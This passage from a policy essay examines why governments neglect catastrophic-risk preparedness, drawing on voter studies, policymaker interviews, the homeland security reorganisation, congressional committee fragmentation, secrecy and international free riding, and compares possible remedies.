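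Both sets of findings could be right if voters like prevention but rarely hear about it. Gilens and colleagues told every respondent what the governor had done, whereas federal preparedness cost less than a dollar per American a year and was easy to miss. Politicians may then mistake voters' silence for indifference. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, reports that legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short says that officials who expect voters to punish spending on prevention are wrong. That goes a little beyond the evidence, because the governor was hypothetical and, in a real election, voters have many other issues to think about.

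Waiting for a disaster to change people's minds is a poor strategy. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, surveyed 2,618 Americans and found that those who had lived through disasters were no more willing to invest in preparedness. Information about what a measure cost and how much damage it would prevent did change support. Interest after a disaster can also fade quickly. Healy and Malhotra cite New Orleans polls taken after Hurricane Katrina. In late 2006, 30% of residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters named hurricane protection as their top concern, though part of the fall comes from counting one answer instead of two.

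Voters may be more likely to reward preparation they can see. *Voters Can Reward Climate Adaptation Policy* finds that the party in charge gained support in Mexico City neighbourhoods that received a programme to help households withstand water shortages. But visible measures don't always win support. *Voter Responses to Climate Adaptation in High-Risk Communities* finds that when California stopped insurers from dropping homeowners in areas exposed to wildfires, the policy had no average effect on support for incumbents.

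All these studies concern familiar dangers. A government could probably justify a grain reserve for a nuclear winter more easily if the same warehouses also supplied towns after ordinary floods.

### What policymakers think is in the way

Voters are only part of the explanation, because officials also neglect tasks that few voters would notice. Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, interviewed 16 people with policy roles in AI or biotechnology. Some were civil servants working for the British government, the U.S. Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and others worked for companies and civil society groups. The interviews took place in late 2019 and 2020 and lasted between 30 and 80 minutes. They covered the dangers of technology over the next 50 to 100 years, how well governments and others were managing them, and what stood in the way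 of doing better. Nathan and Hyams coded the transcripts and grouped the results into four themes:

- **Scepticism.** Interviewees widely thought current arrangements inadequate, and several expected serious reform only after a disaster.
- **Realism.** They blamed rivalry between states and the short-term incentives that officials face.
- **Influence.** They still thought individuals could make a difference, especially by shaping how people talk about an issue before political positions harden.
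- **Governance outside government.** Several had more hope for scientists, companies, funders and professional standards than for ministries.

Nathan and Hyams see the scepticism as a reason to treat catastrophic risks from new technologies as a more unified problem. People in different fields described the same obstacles, so the same general solutions might help in all those fields.

This evidence is suggestive at best. The researchers found their interviewees through trusted contacts and further introductions, and they don't claim that the 16 people represent all policymakers. They didn't choose anyone for expertise in volcanoes or asteroids. Risks that face the same obstacles also don't necessarily need the same institution. Short-term budgets and busy legislators hold back both school repairs and pandemic plans, but that isn't a reason to put one office in charge of both. The interviews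 support general reforms, such as longer-term budgets, more than they support a new body to govern all the risks.

Some of the interviewees would probably have agreed. A health security specialist at the UN said that because of turf battles and mission creep, "no matter what lovely system you want to create, it doesn't work". A senior AI policymaker found it hard to have a meaningful conversation in very general terms. Nathan and Hyams noticed that people dealing with specific problems were more likely to take this view and to prefer building on what already existed. These people may have a stake in existing arrangements, but they also know how they work.

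### What departments have to lose

A department usually has a legal mandate for one field, receives its money for that field and promotes people who do well in it. Suppose an energy official spends a year helping to write a famine plan. If the plan is good, the agriculture ministry gets most of the credit, while the official has a year less of energy work to show when seeking promotion. These incentives can leave the famine plan unwritten even when no one is lazy or hostile.

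Nathan and Hyams's interviews provide some evidence of these pressures. An epidemiologist who had advised governments said that public health agencies struggle to get steady funding because they protect a whole population, while emergencies look like unpredictable exceptions. An intergovernmental civil servant said that staff at WHO and the World Bank respond to their mandates, the news and rival agencies that might win a bigger budget. The evidence on careers is thinner. Nathan and Hyams cite an argument from climate policy research that even well-intentioned senior officials struggle to push for major change while keeping their positions.

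Giving every department a broad duty to reduce catastrophic risk might achieve little. *Policy Regime Perspectives* (May and Jochim, 2012) cites earlier research showing that agencies reinterpret vague instructions to suit their own goals. An energy ministry could relabel a power station it already wanted as a resilience project, and the duty would be too vague for anyone to object on that basis.

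### Homeland security as a test case

After the attacks of September 2001, the United States tried to join many separate fields under the heading of homeland security. The effort was helped by fresh public memory of the attacks, several major laws and a large new department, advantages that advocates of governing catastrophic risk lack.

May, Jochim and Joshua Sapotichne studied the result in 2011. They used the idea of a policy regime, which means all the arrangements for governing a problem, including the ideas, institutions and interest groups involved. A strong regime has a purpose that people share, institutions that direct attention to it and supporters who defend it. As May and Jochim describe the study, the team used records of Congress to test each part:

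| Part of the regime | What the researchers examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Shared idea | Whether agency leaders and interest groups endorsed homeland security in their testimony | Poor understanding and little shared commitment |
| Institutions | Which federal agencies took part in different policy debates, and how divided their attention was | The new department did little to unite the others, which actively resisted encroachment on their turf |
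| Supporters | How the mix of interests at hearings changed after 2001 | No strong constituency among state and local interests |

The study called the regime "anemic". Congressional hearings are an imperfect measure, since witnesses have reasons to flatter or alarm a committee, and agencies may cooperate on matters that never come up in a hearing. The study also can't show whether the country would have been safer without the new department. But if a vivid attack and a new department could not get these agencies to work together, a law about supervolcanoes and nuclear winter is unlikely to do so on its own.

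The regime has lasted anyway. May and Jochim suggest it has done so because terrorism remains a powerful political issue and because contracts and grants have given many people a stake in the system. A catastrophic-risk office could survive in the same way without making anyone much safer.

Other attempts have gone better. May and Jochim credit the Environmental Protection Agency with getting other agencies to attend to pollution in the 1970s, when Congress passed several laws that reinforced one another. Reducing pollution was perhaps a clearer common purpose than homeland security, whose meaning kept changing. May and Jochim also cite Donald Chisholm's finding that agencies work together more because they feel they share a fate than because formal procedures require it.

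The new department also combined 22 agencies and offices. *The Disaster after 9/11* argues that this merger left the department understaffed, underfunded and dysfunctional, and displaced the agencies' original missions. This is a critic's view, but merging agencies that handle catastrophic risks could plausibly cause the same problems. For example, a volcano observatory inside a department focused mainly on terrorism might struggle to replace its seismometers.

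### Why legislatures divide the subject

Congress created the department but did not reorganize its own committees to match. In *Escaping the Entanglement*, Timothy Balunis counts 86 committees and subcommittees that claimed some authority over the department in the 2007–2009 Congress. A committee seat gives a member influence over an agency's money and rules, so members have little reason to give up any of their committee's jurisdiction, even if they agree that the whole arrangement is too complicated.

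When authority over a bill is divided among committees, the bill can fail even if no one opposes its main purpose. Suppose a catastrophic-risk bill needs the approval of five committees, and each has an independent 80% chance of approving it. The bill then has only about a 33% chance of getting through all five, even though each committee supports most such bills.

O'Hara and Murphy (2019) argue in *Turf Wars* that dividing oversight of the Department of Homeland Security among many congressional committees makes the country less secure, shifts power from Congress to the executive branch and takes up the time of the department's leaders. They aren't neutral, since both worked for the House Committee on Homeland Security, which would gain from consolidation. But according to the Congressional Research Service, several other bodies, including the 9/11 Commission, also recommended reorganizing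 the committees.

In 2005, Congress set up two standing committees to handle homeland security but did not replace the old ones. The Heritage Foundation's *Congressional Oversight of Homeland Security in Dire Need of Overhaul* judged the gains relatively minor, partly because the Senate committee also had to oversee the rest of government.

### Secrecy

Planners sometimes need information that other officials have good reason to keep secret. An agriculture ministry preparing for a nuclear winter would like to know which cities might burn, because that affects how much soot would block the sun. But that depends partly on secret military targets. Health planners would like to know which engineered pathogens the intelligence agencies fear most, but this information could also help terrorists.

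Researchers call knowledge that is itself dangerous an information hazard. Nathan and Hyams cite the theory of nuclear fission in the 1930s and, today, the method for making a highly dangerous and infectious pathogen. Keeping such knowledge secret protects the public, but it also separates the people who understand a threat from those who would have to deal with its effects. It is hard to know how much this harms planning, because outsiders can't compare their plans with the ones they would have written with the evidence.

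One remedy is to share the expected consequences of a catastrophe while keeping its causes secret. The defence ministry could tell the agriculture ministry to plan for three years with half the normal harvest, without revealing any targets. A few people with security clearance would still have to check the assumptions, since a careless estimate would otherwise go unchallenged.

The group with access to the material should stay small. As an invented example, suppose each person with access had an independent 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year. Fifty people would then have about a 5% chance of at least one leak, and 500 would have about a 39% chance. A central unit with a few cleared staff could therefore help several departments at once, whereas sharing the material widely for the sake of a whole-of-government approach could create a new danger.

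### Free riding between countries

Much protection against global catastrophe helps people who haven't paid for it. Suppose a disease-monitoring network costs $10 billion and brings $5 billion of benefits to each of 20 countries. Together they would gain $90 billion after costs. But a country that paid for it alone would lose $5 billion, and each would do best if the others paid. Every government can therefore support the network in principle and wait for someone else to fund it.

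The temptation to free ride depends on the protective measure and the country. Deflecting an asteroid that threatened to devastate the whole globe would protect everyone, so governments are strongly tempted to leave the work to others. The temptation is weaker for a grain reserve, which mainly protects the country that owns it. Large countries also benefit enough from some measures to justify acting alone. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package passes their cautious cost-benefit test when only American lives are counted and the United States pays the full cost. Free riding therefore does little to excuse a large country's neglect of its own resilience.

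Competition between countries is harder to deal with. The director of one nongovernmental organization told Nathan and Hyams that if one country regulates a risky technology, businesses may go elsewhere. The health security specialist said that leaders who have something scarce, such as a vaccine, will serve their own citizens first because voters would punish them otherwise.

Nathan and Hyams describe proposals for states to make a collective commitment under existing international law, and for taxes or limits on research that endangers others. A tax in one country could push the research abroad, so a tax would work best as part of an international agreement. Such agreements aren't hopeless, since the International Health Regulations exist even though short-sighted, selfish states might never have written them. The same health specialist attributed the regulations to momentum, saying that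 people keep working on what is already in front of them.

### What does "preparedness" mean to a treasury?

Departments also lack a common language. The health specialist said that when a health ministry asks for money for "preparedness", treasury officials want to know what the word means and what return they will get, but they have no standard definition to use in a budget.

The phrase "global catastrophic risk" can itself put officials off. One interviewee said it scares senior leaders and suggested "tail end risk mitigation", which sounds more like the work risk officials already do. Another hoped that within three to five years people could mention the subject to a four-star general without looking like a "doomsday prepper". Nathan and Hyams conclude that familiar terms are more likely to persuade officials, but that the broader label might still help make the public aware of the danger.

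Their advice seems sensible, but it comes from a few conversations, and nobody in the study tested one phrase against another. Familiar words can also become too vague, as the many British plans with "resilience" in their titles suggest. The treasury's questions are fair. A request for enough grain to feed 30 million people for 18 months is easier to cost than a request for preparedness, and makes sense even to someone who has never heard of global catastrophic risk.

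### Which obstacles would joint governance remove?

Nathan and Hyams distinguish neglect that happens almost by accident from neglect that powerful interests have reason to preserve. Joint governance is much better suited to correcting the accidental kind. One interviewee compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs, who have no time for anything but the next task. A central unit could keep rare dangers on the agenda, agree definitions with the treasury and add up benefits that fall across several departments.

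The unit would do much less about voters or foreign rivals. A government can negotiate better when its ministries agree, but its partners still have their own reasons to let others pay. Voters might also never notice such an obscure unit.

A cross-domain approach would probably worsen turf conflict, because it would create new plans that take resources from departments. An energy ministry, for example, has good reason to fight a famine plan that takes away its fuel. Resistance probably depends on how much a department stands to lose. A joint study needs only data and staff time, and a new fund may even bring in money. A power to overrule ministers threatens their authority, and a merger can threaten an agency's identity. Reformers should therefore ask for no more control than a task requires.

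### Comparing the remedies

Reformers mostly propose new legal duties, protected budgets, stronger parliamentary scrutiny, or additions to existing government processes. The evidence for all four is weak because it comes from single cases or from other fields.

| Remedy | Where it could help most | Best evidence for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty with a deadline | Tasks that no department wants | The 2022 Act's dated assessment appeared, though late; its undated annex has no public version | Agencies can comply on paper |
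| Protected budget | Work that needs steady funding for years | The Rough Sleepers Unit had its own money and met its target | It protects bad programmes too |
| Parliamentary scrutiny | Departments that judge their own readiness | Inquiries have exposed serious gaps | Legislators can criticize for years without changing anything |
| Addition to existing processes | Turf conflict and distrust of new systems | Interviewees described small changes that worked | The addition may become a formality |

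A legal duty needs money and people who will defend it. May and Jochim describe how many chief supporters of the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, which made American schools more accountable for results, later wanted the federal government to retreat. Researchers blamed inadequate funding and weak state capacity, among other causes. By contrast, disability rights advocates were critical to both passing the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 and carrying it out. Few people would campaign in the same way for a catastrophic incident annex.

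A protected budget could help create such supporters. If a fund paid for hospital generators every year, hospitals would have a reason to defend it. A protected budget would also reduce sudden cuts. Healy and Malhotra found that federal preparedness spending, excluding grants to firefighters, fell from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 in the three years before the 2004 election. But steady funding can sustain a policy whether or not it works. May and Jochim say that federal funding and seized assets have been critical to sustaining the American war on drugs. A catastrophic-risk fund should therefore come with conditions for ending it.

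More scrutiny is useful only if it is better organized. In Congress, a new committee would add to the 86 that already exist. A legislature could instead name one existing committee to lead on catastrophic risk, give it access to secret plans and set deadlines for other committees to respond. The modest gains since 2005 suggest that members would resist, so this reform may depend on party leaders willing to offend their own committee chairs.

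Adding catastrophic risk to existing processes provokes the least resistance. One of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees described helping a congressional aide slightly change the wording of a directive, which sent a significant amount of money to relevant ethics research. The aide's boss, a member of Congress, had little interest in the subject, and the change needed no new institution. However, this is one person's account of their own success, and funding research doesn't necessarily reduce risk.

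New institutions, such as commissioners who speak for future generations, did not come up naturally in the interviews. Nathan and Hyams argue that anyone who proposes them must explain how the institutions would withstand the interests that could undermine them.

It makes sense to start with existing processes and use stronger tools where they fail. For example, after a finance ministry tests its budget against a failed harvest, each department could report what it would change. If no department was responsible for a task such as rationing, the legislature could assign it by law, with a deadline and funding.
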